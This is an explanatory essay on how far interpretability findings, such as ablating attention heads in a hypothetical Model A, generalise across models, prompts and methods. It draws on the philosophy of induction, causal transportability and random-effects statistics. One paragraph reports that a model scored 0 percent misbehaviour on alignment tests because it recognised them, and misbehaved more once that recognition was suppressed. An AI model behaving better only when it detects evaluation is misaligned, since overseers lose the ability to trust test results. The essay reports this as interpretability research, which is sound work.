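# Calibrating scientific claims to their experimental scope

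## What the scope of a scientific claim is

The scope of a scientific claim is the set of systems, data, conditions and methods for which the evidence supports it. Nearly every experiment tests fewer cases than its conclusion covers. A drug trial enrols some patients, a psychology experiment tests some students, and a study of artificial intelligence examines one or two models. Researchers generalise from these cases, often with good reason, but a conclusion overreaches when it covers more cases than the evidence supports. Readers often cannot tell from the wording how broadly the researchers meant the conclusion to apply.

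In a hypothetical study, a team tests one language model, Model A, on 900 template prompts such as "When Anna and Paul sat down to eat, Paul passed the salt to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The team switches off three of the model's attention heads, which are small components, and the probability of the right name falls by 60 percentage points on average. It falls by 80 points on the 600 short prompts and 20 points on the 300 long ones. The team publishes the result as "Language models copy names with three heads".

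That title is a generic statement, a sentence about a kind of thing with no quantity or condition attached. It omits the model, the random seed that set the model's starting state, the training text, the templates, how the team switched the heads off, and what the team measured. A reader who sees only the title would not know that the effect was four times larger on short prompts than on long ones.

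### Language models, heads and circuits

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a large body of text. Nobody writes down the rules by which the trained model prefers one token, such as "Anna", to another, such as "Paul", so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for them afterwards. They typically produce mechanistic claims, which are claims about which internal parts of a system produce a behaviour, and how.

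Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. At each position, a head distributes a total weight of 1 across that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the position's list. If a head at the end of the sentence puts most of its weight on "Anna" and copies the information there, "Anna" becomes more likely as the next word. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

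A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest is disabled. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a 26-head circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Paul. The paper's subtitle names the model where they found it, GPT-2 small.

Researchers test such claims by interfering with the network. Ablation disables a component to see what changes. "Disabling" still leaves a choice, since one can set the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about who was who. Activation patching instead replaces a component's internal values with those from another input, for example the same sentence with different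 names. Either way the effect is a subtraction:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component altered)

M is whatever the researchers chose to measure. For Model A, M is the probability of the right name, and the average effect is 60 points.

Faithfulness reverses the experiment: researchers keep the circuit, disable everything else, and ask how much of the full model's behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define it as

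faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the score of the whole network, m(C) that of the circuit alone and m(∅) that of the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces all of the behaviour and 0 means none. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison. In GPT-2 small the raw score of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. With only the circuit running the gap was about 3.10, or 87 percent of the original. The team behind Model A never ran its three heads alone, so it has no faithfulness figure to report.

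### What a claim can be too wide about

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture (the number, size and layout of its parts), its starting parameters and its training data. Changing any one of these produces a different instance, which may not contain the same mechanism.

The first part of a claim's scope is the architecture it was tested on. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ran the same name task on two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and counted how many heads had to be ablated before each model lost 80 percent of its score. The three Pythia models took five, two and three ablations, and each of the three Qwen2.5 models took one. Heads in Qwen2.5 share some of their parameters in groups, so one ablation may disturb several heads at once, and the counts may not be fully comparable.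 *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests the opposite, that models with separate heads depend more on single heads than models with grouped ones. The largest effect of any one head was to flip 43 to 63 percent of answers in models with separate heads, against 20 percent in models with grouped heads. According to both papers, a finding from one design may not hold in the other. Venkatesh's title goes further and attributes the difference to architecture, but Venkatesh concedes in the limitations section that the two families also differ in training data and training recipe.

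A model's starting parameters matter even when everything else is equal. Developers set them at random, and a number called the seed determines their values. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared versions of the smallest Pythia model trained from different seeds. The ability to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word developed in much the same way in all of them, but the layer that held the key attention heads varied. A claim about the behaviour would therefore have carried over between seeds, but a claim about which layer held the heads would not.

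The effect of training data is harder to isolate, because few models differ only in their data. Trott points out that research and commercial interests determine which models exist, so even the full set of available models is a poor sample of the possible ones. For example, a model trained mainly on computer code might be less likely to develop attention heads that copy people's names.

The remaining dimensions belong to the test. Accuracy on the name task looks like a plain fact about GPT-2 small, yet published figures disagree:

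| Source | Result for GPT-2 small | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.3% | the right name scores above the wrong name |
| Mueller and colleagues | 92% | the model generates the right name |

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a third figure, 79.7 percent, from its own run of prompts. These numbers may all be correct, because they measure slightly different things under the same task name.

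Changing the prompt can change the result much more. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. The comparison input in activation patching also affects what is being tested. Mueller and colleagues observe that swapping one name for a random one tests whether the model picks the right name over the random one, not whether it produces the right name at all.

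The scope of a claim includes the method and metric behind it, because changing either can change the result. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) made small, seemingly reasonable changes to how they measured faithfulness and often got significantly different scores for a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence for an interpretation. "Three heads matter" is therefore shorthand for "three heads matter under this ablation method and this output metric".

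The last part of a claim's scope is its date. Companies replace their models, so a phrase like "the company's production model" refers to something else a year later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity by naming Claude 3.5 Haiku as their subject, giving its release month, and calling it Anthropic's lightweight production model only "as of this writing".

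### Breadth and strength

All these dimensions concern a claim's breadth, the number of cases it covers. A claim also has a strength, which is how much it asserts about each case. The team could report a correlation, for instance that the three heads attend to the right name whenever Model A answers correctly. It could report the effect of an intervention, which is what it measured. Or it could claim that the model copies names through these heads alone. Readers may well take "copy names with three heads" in this last sense.

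The data do not support it. On long prompts, the ablation lowered the result by only 20 points. Other components may supply the name there, or Model A may have given the right name a low probability to begin with, and the size of the drop doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues found a clearer example of this problem. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the score gap fell by just 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the original heads were unimportant. Hu and colleagues explain that such results mislead because the outcome of an ablation reflects both the missing component and how the rest of the network responds to its absence. An ablation can therefore show that a head matters without showing what it does.

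Complete mechanisms are rare. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour and is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Even a circuit that reproduced every output might not match the model's internal steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of match, and defines a match with internal steps only relative to a given distribution of data.

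A narrow claim can still be stronger than its evidence supports, such as "in Model A, on these 900 prompts, three heads are the entire mechanism". A very broad claim can be sound if it is only about a correlation and someone has checked that correlation in a well-chosen sample of models. The invented title is both too strong and too broad, and fixing one problem would not fix the other.

### Describing one system or seeking general laws

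How much breadth a study needs depends on its purpose. Idiographic research describes an individual case, while nomothetic research seeks general laws and treats the cases it examines as a sample from a target population, the set of systems the claim is meant to cover.

Trott argues that work on neural network mechanisms is mostly nomothetic, meaning that it seeks general laws. The field's leading authors describe "universal" circuits as a goal, and Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on why universality matters. If mechanisms recur across models, researchers can catalogue them once, much as chemists did with the elements. If they do not, researchers must concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stop changing every year. On this view, researchers who study one model should explain which other models their findings apply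 to, and Trott finds that the field has no clear principles for doing so.

The reply is that interpretability need not seek laws. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2025) opens with a case that supports this. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its alignment tests and found a misbehaviour rate of 0 percent, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The finding only had to hold for the model Anthropic was about to release, and it would have been just as useful if the same method failed on every other model.

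Trott grants that generalisation is no concern for work of this kind. A related objection is that automated tools may soon let researchers find each new model's circuits from scratch, so that nobody needs to extrapolate. Trott answers that researchers would still want a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of all the results. This seems a good reason to look for laws, but it doesn't show that any particular study has found one. Current practice is closer to description than to law, and the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) calls most work in the field "fundamentally descriptive". Researchers who hope for a law but have described a single case can easily overclaim, just by leaving the model's name out of the title.

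### The title at three breadths

Suppose the team keeps the strength of its claim fixed at what it measured, the effect of an intervention, and varies only the breadth.

- **This model on these prompts:** "Switching off three attention heads in Model A lowers the probability of the right name by 60 points on 900 template prompts." The experiment supports this as it stands, though the abstract should give the 80 and the 20.
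- **This model family:** "In the Model A family, name copying depends on three attention heads." This covers other sizes and other seeds, none of which the team has tested. It might hold for the number of heads and fail for their location, so the team would have to decide which of the two it means.
- **All language models:** "In language models, name copying depends on three attention heads." This covers every developer's models, including those that nobody has built yet. The number is already in trouble: by Venkatesh's count, only one of six models took exactly three ablations to lose 80 percent of its score.

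## What a single case can and cannot establish

A single case, such as the experiment on Model A, can settle some questions outright. The experiment shows that three attention heads do much of the name copying in at least one language model, at least on the team's 900 prompts. It therefore also shows that training can produce such a model, and it refutes any universal claim that excludes one. If another group had tested fifty models and concluded that no language model relies on so few heads, Model A would disprove that conclusion.

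A counterexample refutes a general claim only if the observation behind it is correct. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher of science John Norton quotes an ancient counterexample from the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Most animals move their lower jaw, but the crocodile moves its upper jaw, so it is false that every animal moves its lower jaw. The argument is valid, but crocodiles in fact open their mouths with the lower jaw like other animals. A bug in the team's ablation code would invalidate its counterexample in the same way. Even a sound counterexample does not rule out weaker claims, such as "Most language models spread name copying over dozens of heads," which is compatible with everything the team found.

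The title "Language models copy names with three heads" suggests more than that such a mechanism exists. A reader could take it to mean that the mechanism is common, typical, universal or even necessary, and one case supports none of these claims.

To call the mechanism common, the team would have to know what share of models has it. Even if Model A were drawn at random from all language models, its result would rule out only shares below 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and teams rarely pick their models at random. To call the mechanism typical, the team would have to know how models vary, because Model A is ordinary if most models use two to four heads but unusual if most use twenty to forty. "Universal" means that every model has the mechanism. "Necessary" is a stronger claim, that no model could copy names in any other way, and a study of one model cannot show what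 other models are unable to do.

The experiment doesn't even show that the heads are necessary within Model A. *Position*, a paper that applies the theory of causation to interpretability, treats necessity as a claim about a particular input, that the output for this prompt would have been different without these heads. The average fall of 20 points across the 300 long prompts doesn't establish this for each prompt, because the average would be the same if the probability fell by 80 points on 75 of them and did not change on the other 225.

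### Why one instance is sometimes enough

Scientists nevertheless generalise from single cases all the time, and they are often right. In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill wrote that whoever could explain why one case is sometimes enough to generalise from, while a great many sometimes are not, "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients". He observed that when a chemist reports the properties of a new substance, other chemists accept after one careful experiment that every sample will have them. Yet one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow would outweigh every sighting of a black one.

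Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, answers Mill with a pair of inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, therefore all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, therefore all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples is so safe that chemistry textbooks print melting points found this way. The same inference about wax is weak, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Both inferences have the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B", so the form can't be what makes the one about bismuth good. Norton argues that requiring the As to be uniform doesn't repair the rule, because nobody can say in general what "uniform" means here. Either the definition mentions particular facts about bismuth and wax, so the rule is no longer general, or it is circular, because it counts things as uniform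 when the inference works for them.

In his material theory of induction, Norton argues that facts about the subject justify the inference. Samples of a chemical element generally agree in their physical properties, so a chemist can generalise from a few pieces of bismuth to all of it. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, but chemists know of this risk and can check for it. There is no comparable fact about wax to justify generalising from a few samples.

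The inference still depends on such facts when it is restated in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that all samples melt at a certain temperature, and let q be the chance that a given sample would melt there even if H were false. If the samples are independent, n samples that melt at that temperature multiply the odds on H by (1/q)ⁿ. One sample raises the odds a hundredfold if q = 0.01, while ten samples less than triple them if q = 0.9. These numbers illustrate Mill's contrast between one instance and thousands, but q and the starting odds have to come from knowledge of bismuth, wax or crows.

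### Marie Curie's radium chloride

Marie Curie made a bolder generalisation in her 1903 doctoral thesis, which Norton (2019) uses as his main example in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*. Curie had extracted a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride from several tons of uranium ore residue. She reported that its crystals looked exactly like those of barium chloride, and she meant this to hold for all radium chloride, not just her sample. Ten years later, Ernest Rutherford repeated the claim for radium salts without qualification in his survey of radioactive substances.

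The form of an inference is not enough to justify generalizing from one sample. Curie's specks of radium chloride were in Paris, she had prepared them, and they weighed less than half a gram, but none of this was a reason to think the same was true of all radium chloride.

Chemists knew which properties of crystals carry over from one sample to the next because they had spent the previous century finding out. Outward shape can vary between samples of the same substance. Common salt normally forms cubes, for example, but can form octahedra if urea is present. The crystal system, which depends on the lengths and angles of a crystal's axes, usually stays the same, though some substances crystallise in more than one system, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. Even if radium chloride had turned out to have a second crystal form, Curie's wording, "the same as barium chloride", would still have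 been right if barium chloride had one too, which is probable because radium behaves much like barium chemically.

So Curie could rely on a kind whose members resemble one another, and she described it at the right level of detail. A more exact description, such as the precise shape of one needle, would not have been true of the next crystal.

### Which facts could do this for neural networks

"Language model" is a term like "wax", which covers varied mixtures, rather than "bismuth", which names a single element. It covers models with different architectures, training texts and training methods, and nobody has established that they generally share the same circuits. A finding from one model is more likely to generalize within a narrower kind of model.

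Generalizing from a single case is safest across exact copies, where one case is enough. Every copy of Model A has the same parameters, so a result from one copy should hold for all of them, much as a result from one sample of bismuth should hold for other samples. The inference is weaker if someone has altered the copy, for example by rounding its parameters to save memory, and weaker still if someone has trained it on new text.

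A model's design can also support a conclusion. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so any standard transformer that takes the right name from earlier in the sentence must use at least one of them to do it. This follows from the design without any experiment. The design doesn't determine how many heads are used, so the "three" in the invented title is the team's discovery, and only "heads" could hold across all these models.

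Models that share a recipe but not their parameters fall between these two. In Rivière and Trott's comparison of seeds, an ability developed similarly across models, but its attention heads were in different locations. This resembles the early work on crystals, when chemists were still learning that a crystal's system generalises but its shape does not. Extending the pattern to other abilities and larger models also means generalising from very few cases.

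If circuits were universal, as some researchers hope, a single case would support much broader claims. Mill similarly proposed that nature is uniform, so that what is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, but he admitted that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". Norton argues that this difficulty is fatal because any description precise enough to use has counterexamples. The claim that mechanisms recur across models has the same problem until someone specifies which mechanisms, in which models, and what counts as the same mechanism.

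On Norton's account, an inference is good if the fact that licenses it is true, even if the researchers don't know that fact. The claim in the invented title could therefore turn out to be correct, but readers have no reason to believe it until somebody states the licensing fact and gives evidence for it.

### The regress objection

The best-known objection to Norton is that any fact that licenses an induction is itself a generalisation, so another fact must license it, and so on. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds a similar theory, made this objection. An observation supports a hypothesis only relative to background assumptions, and if one keeps asking what supports those assumptions, one eventually reaches bare observations, which are too limited to support anything general. Samir Okasha had much the same worry. Norton had suggested that some chains of justification end in brute facts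 of experience, and Okasha replied that if brute facts need no licence, it is unclear why every induction should need one.

Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, replies that the objection assumes that science is built like a tower, with observations at the bottom and each layer resting only on those below. In a mature science, the support runs in many directions. Samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature because they consist of vast numbers of atoms of one type in one arrangement. This explanation draws on chemists' work identifying the elements and on physicists' separate work on the structure of atoms. Tracing the support further back leads to more ordinary science and never reaches a layer of bare observations.

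Norton says researchers can start a science by adopting a licensing fact provisionally, using it, and finding independent support for it later. He accepts that some of the resulting chains of support will form circles, but argues that a circle is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined, which a critic would have to show in the particular case.

Norton's reply depends on the science being mature, and interpretability has few settled results that could help determine whether a second model contains Model A's three heads. The team can still provisionally assume that models from the same recipe share the mechanism, label this as an assumption, and test it.

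### Carrying a result to new prompts

Sometimes the new case differs from the old one in a known way, and researchers can adjust the result instead of just repeating it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

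P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the treatment, and do(x) means that the experimenters impose it, as opposed to observing who happens to take it.
- y is the outcome, and z is the group, here an age group.
- P stands for probabilities in the population that the researchers studied (Los Angeles), and P* for probabilities in the target population (New York).
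- P(y|do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in group z under the treatment, which the trial provides.
- P*(z) is the share of the target population in group z, which requires only a count.
- Σ_z means that one adds up the products over all groups.

The left-hand side is the quantity that nobody has measured, the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there received the treatment.

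For Model A, x is the ablation, y is the right name, and z is the length of the prompt. The formula gives the probability of the right name with the heads off, and the same sum gives it with the heads on. The effect is the difference between the two, so effects average with the same weights. On the team's own prompts, two thirds of which were short, this gives 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 20 = 60 points. Suppose a company wants to know what to expect from its users, and only 10 percent of their prompts are short:

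0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 points

That is less than half the published figure, though the model is the same. The 60 depends on the mixture of prompts that the team happened to write. A reader who knows the 80 and the 20 can work out the figure for any other mixture, which will always lie between the two.

This assumes that the ablation has the same effect on the company's short prompts as on the team's, and likewise for long prompts. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can fail, using an example with language skill in place of age. In the example, skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age, a New Yorker will tend to be younger than an Angeleno with equal skill. The two will then tend to respond differently, so weighting by skill would give the wrong answer.

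Prompt length could be a stand-in of this kind. Perhaps the distance between the names and the gap weakens the effect, and the team's long prompts are long because they have an extra sentence in between. If the company's long prompts have their extra text at the beginning, the ablation might cause an 80-point drop on those too. The true figure would then be 80, but the formula would have predicted 26. The team couldn't detect this mistake by counting short and long prompts. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the same data can fit two causal stories that call for different formulas, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the mechanism.

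The intervention also must not change the variable used to form the groups. In another of their examples, z is a biological marker that the drug changes, so the weights have to reflect the marker's distribution after treatment. Prompt length meets this requirement, since switching off a head doesn't change it. Grouping prompts by a later head's activity would not, because ablating one head can change the activity of later heads, as it did in GPT-2 small.

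### When the model itself changes

Pearl and Bareinboim track such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. An unmarked variable is assumed to work the same way in both. If every variable is marked, the experiment in one population provides no information about the other.

When the company runs new prompts through Model A, only the prompts need a mark, because the parameters that turn a prompt into an output haven't changed. In a different model, Model B, the parameters have changed too, so the output also needs a mark. The company can then no longer assume that the effect within each prompt type is the same in both models. The formula would still return 26 for Model B, but its inputs, 80 and 20, were measured on Model A. It is also unclear which intervention on Model B the 26 would refer to,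 because head 7 in layer 9 of one model doesn't automatically correspond to any head in another.

*Position* attributes failures of model editing to unexamined assumptions of this sort. In these failures, researchers change a fact stored in a model, but the old answer comes back when someone rephrases the question. This explanation is plausible, but the paper calls the failures "predictable" while listing as an open question whether the theory can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts the edit will apply to.

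Reporting habits may be part of the trouble. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers look careful when they list what might go wrong, but they invite criticism when they state an assumption explicitly. The team's assumption, stated explicitly, would be something like "Model B has heads that do the same job, and its other components compensate for their loss to the same degree", which a critic could test.

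To use Model A as a guide to Model B, the team must know that the two are similar enough. But if it can learn this only by working out how Model B copies names, it will already have its answer and won't need Model A. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two cases are likely to differ in ways that matter. Comparing a late stage often helps, because an early difference can affect the outcome only through the stages after it. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. To find out which animal was the better guide to humans without giving people the poison, toxicologists compared how the liver processes it in all three species. Mice were much better than rats at neutralising its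 harmful product, and humans resembled rats at that stage.

The team could likewise check one late stage in Model B by testing whether a few heads at the end of the sentence put most of their weight on the right name. If none do, the team has learned with little work that Model A is a poor guide. Finding such heads would only slightly strengthen the case that the two models are similar, because a network can have parallel routes to the same output and a check on one route may miss the others.

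Steel's method also fits neural networks less well than it fits toxicology, because a team with access to Model B's parameters can run the ablation there, while toxicologists can't experiment freely on humans. Extrapolation matters most for models that a company keeps closed or that nobody has built yet, but outsiders can't compare the internal stages of those models either. The method is probably most useful when there are dozens of open models and a full search for the relevant heads takes a lot of work in each. The team can then quickly compare one stage across the models to decide which ones to study properly.

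### Negative results are just as local

A model's failure is no better evidence about other models than its success is. "Language models cannot do X" is a claim about every model, so a single success refutes it. "Model A cannot do X" is also universal in that it covers every prompt and every method of eliciting an answer, whereas 900 failures show only that Model A fails on those 900 prompts.

The same goes for failed searches inside a network. Suppose the team ablates three heads in Model B that look like the ones in Model A, and the output barely changes. The team has learned that those heads matter little in Model B under that ablation, but three other heads might still perform the function found in Model A.

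Negative claims also go out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argues that language researchers, often in reaction to hype, had made misleading claims about the limits of their best systems. One of his main examples is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who found that adding distracting sentences to a reading test lowered the average score of sixteen published models from 75 to 36 percent. The result was sound and the sample fairly large, but later papers kept citing it as evidence about newer systems that were built and trained differently. Bowman thought such claims did more harm than they seemed to, because they damaged researchers' credibility and left people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

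Negative claims about mathematical reasoning in language models can go out of date quickly. In March 2025 Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the proofs. The models averaged under 5 percent, and the paper concluded that current language models were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. A revised version added a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 percent. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The March scores are still correct for the models tested, but within four months "current language models" referred to different models.

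## Why many measurements on one model say little about other models

The team behind Model A took 900 measurements, enough to estimate the average effect in that model to within a point or two. But all 900 come from the same model, so they can't show how much the effect varies between models, and the team's title is about language models in general. Psychologists have argued about the same mistake for more than fifty years, usually in studies that generalized from a sample of words without accounting for how much words differ.

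### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. The psychologist tests 100 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they recognise the nouns faster, by a margin too large to be chance. The usual analysis accounts for chance in which people took part, but not in which words were picked. Some words are easier because they are short or common, and with only 20 of each kind, one list may be easier by luck. Another psychologist with new lists could find the opposite. Testing a thousand more people on the first lists would only make it more certain that those 20 nouns are easier than those 20 verbs.

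Statisticians call a factor random if the analysis treats its values as a sample from a larger population, and fixed if it treats them as the only values of interest. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers treat their words as fixed in the statistics and then draw a conclusion about the language as a whole. Researchers at the time measured the evidence for a difference with a statistic called F, which is larger when the evidence is stronger. Clark proposed calculating it once across participants (F₁) and once across words (F₂), and then combining the two:

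min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂, so strong evidence across people can't make up for weak evidence across words. For example, if F₁ (across people) is 50 and F₂ (across words) is 2, min F′ is about 1.9.

Three years later Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often each test produces false positives. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced them at least ten times as often as intended. Clark's correction, min F′, was very conservative when the words varied little, so it would tend to miss real differences.

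### Yarkoni's general version

In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that the same fallacy arises with tasks, instructions, experimenters, research sites and anything else, besides words, that a conclusion generalises over but the statistics treat as fixed. Most psychologists treat only their participants as random, which assumes that every other factor contributes exactly zero variation. Yarkoni complains that researchers forget this assumption as soon as they start writing the discussion.

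Yarkoni distinguishes random factors from fixed ones by asking whether a second study could change the factor and still count as a replication of the first. If it could, the factor is random. In a paper titled "Language models copy names with three heads", the model is a random factor, because repeating the experiment on Model B would test the same claim. If the paper were about Model A alone, the model would be a fixed factor.

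Yarkoni's main example is verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a criminal's face become worse at picking it out of a line-up. The original 1990 experiment used one video of one culprit. In 2014 Alogna and colleagues repeated it at 31 sites with over 2,000 participants and reported a "robust" effect in one of two conditions. Every site used the same video and line-up, so strictly the project established only that describing this one face makes people worse at picking it out of this one line-up.

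Yarkoni reanalysed the public data and added a term for the variation that other videos would have produced. A single video can't show how large that variation is, so Yarkoni tried several values:

| Assumed spread of the effect across videos and procedures | Result for verbal overshadowing in general |
|---|---|
| 0 (the usual analysis) | a clear effect |
| 0.05 | the 95% interval includes negative values, so describing a face might help |
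| 0.5 | the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 0.91 |

The scale only runs from −1 to 1, so the last interval excludes almost nothing. (Yarkoni labels the assumed values as variances. They make sense only as standard deviations, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25.)

Yarkoni calls the assumption of 0.5 fairly conservative, which is hard to accept because a value that large would mean that in about a third of all possible versions of the experiment, the effect of describing the face differed from the average by more than 50 percentage points. The middle row is more persuasive because it assumes less variation between videos than the 0.075 that Yarkoni estimated between sites showing the same video, and even then the general claim fails. A timing error in the project also suggests that small changes matter. It led the labs to run two versions of the procedure, and the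 effect was markedly stronger when the task came 20 minutes after the video than when it followed immediately.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, agrees with nearly all of this. He recommends thinking of any experiment as one of many possible studies, each with its own true effect, even if researchers have run only one. He adds that a result may not hold even for the case studied. Someone who rolls a die ten times and gets three sixes has learned almost nothing about that die. The Model A result doesn't have this problem, because 900 prompts are plenty to support a claim about that model.

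### The standard error of the 60-point fall

Let every model have its own average fall in the probability of the right name, and let individual prompts scatter around that average. If a team tests M independent models on n prompts each, the variance of the overall average is

variance = σ_b²/M + σ_p²/(Mn)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation in how much the average fall varies between models, and σ_p is the standard deviation between prompts within a model. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the team's average would typically be from the true average if the team repeated the study with new models and prompts.

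Suppose that σ_p is 30 points, most of which comes from the gap between short and long prompts. For a claim about Model A alone, differences between models don't matter, and the standard error is 30/√900 = 1 point. For a claim about models in general they do matter. If σ_b is 20 points, the standard error is

√(20²/1 + 30²/900) = √401 ≈ 20 points

Extra prompts would not help. With nine million of them the answer would still be 20, because the first term depends only on the number of models. If the team had instead divided its 900 measurements among ten independent models, with 90 prompts each, the standard error would have been

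√(20²/10 + 30²/900) = √41 ≈ 6.4 points

for the same number of measurements, though finding the corresponding heads in ten models would take far more work than finding them in one.

The weak point of this calculation is the assumed spread of 20 points between models, which the team can't estimate from its own data. Researchers estimate that spread from the squared distances between each model's average and the overall average, divided by M − 1. With one model, both the distance and the divisor are zero, so the formula gives no estimate. The standard error for models in general is therefore roughly the spread the team assumes, about 5 points if it assumes 5 and about 40 if it assumes 40. Earlier studies that measured the same effect across seeds or sizes could suggest a reasonable value. Leaving the spread out of the calculation amounts to assuming it is zero, which is the least plausible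 value.

Even ten models give only a rough estimate of the spread between models. If the models' averages follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 20 is compatible with a true spread from about 14 to 37.

The formula also assumes that each model gets its own prompts. Teams usually run the same prompts on every model, and the heads may matter unusually little on the same prompt in several models. Testing more models doesn't average out the resulting error. At worst, the second term becomes 30²/90, and the standard error for ten models rises from 6.4 to about 7.1 points.

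All these figures are for the average across models. A company that wants to predict the ablation's effect on one new model also has to account for how far that model may differ from the average. With ten models tested, the uncertainty is √(20² + 41), or about 21 points, so a fall of 40 or 80 in the new model would not be surprising.

### Models from one family

Ten models are worth less than ten if they are related. Models from the same developer share much of their design and training text, so if the heads matter more than average in one of them, they probably do in the others too. Let r be the correlation between the effects in any two of the models. Each pair then adds a covariance of rσ_b² to the sum, and the between-model part of the variance becomes

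(σ_b²/M) × (1 + (M − 1)r)

An estimate from M models in one family has the same variance as an estimate from M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent models, where r is the share of the variance between models that lies between families. If r = 0.5, ten models from one family are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models, and the standard error rises to about 15 points. Models from one family can never be equivalent to more than 1/r independent models, which is two in this case, so adding a hundred more would barely reduce the standard error.

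Choosing the models differently helps much more. The table assumes 900 measurements in every row, a correlation of 0.5 within a family and none between families:

| Models tested | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|
| One model | 20 points |
| Ten models from one family | 15 points |
| Two models from each of five families | 7.8 points |
| Ten unrelated models | 6.4 points |

Testing related models also makes the result look more certain than it is, because their results vary less than those of models in general. On these numbers, a team that tested ten related models and treated them as independent would typically calculate a standard error of about 4.6 points, when the correct figure was 15. Its results would be consistent mostly because it had chosen similar models.

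### When every tested model has the mechanism

Researchers often want to report whether models have a mechanism at all, and not how large its effect is. Suppose that a team tests k models, drawn independently from some population, and finds the three heads in every one. If a share p of the population lacks them, the probability of k successes in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the largest share that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

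p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Share of models that may still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

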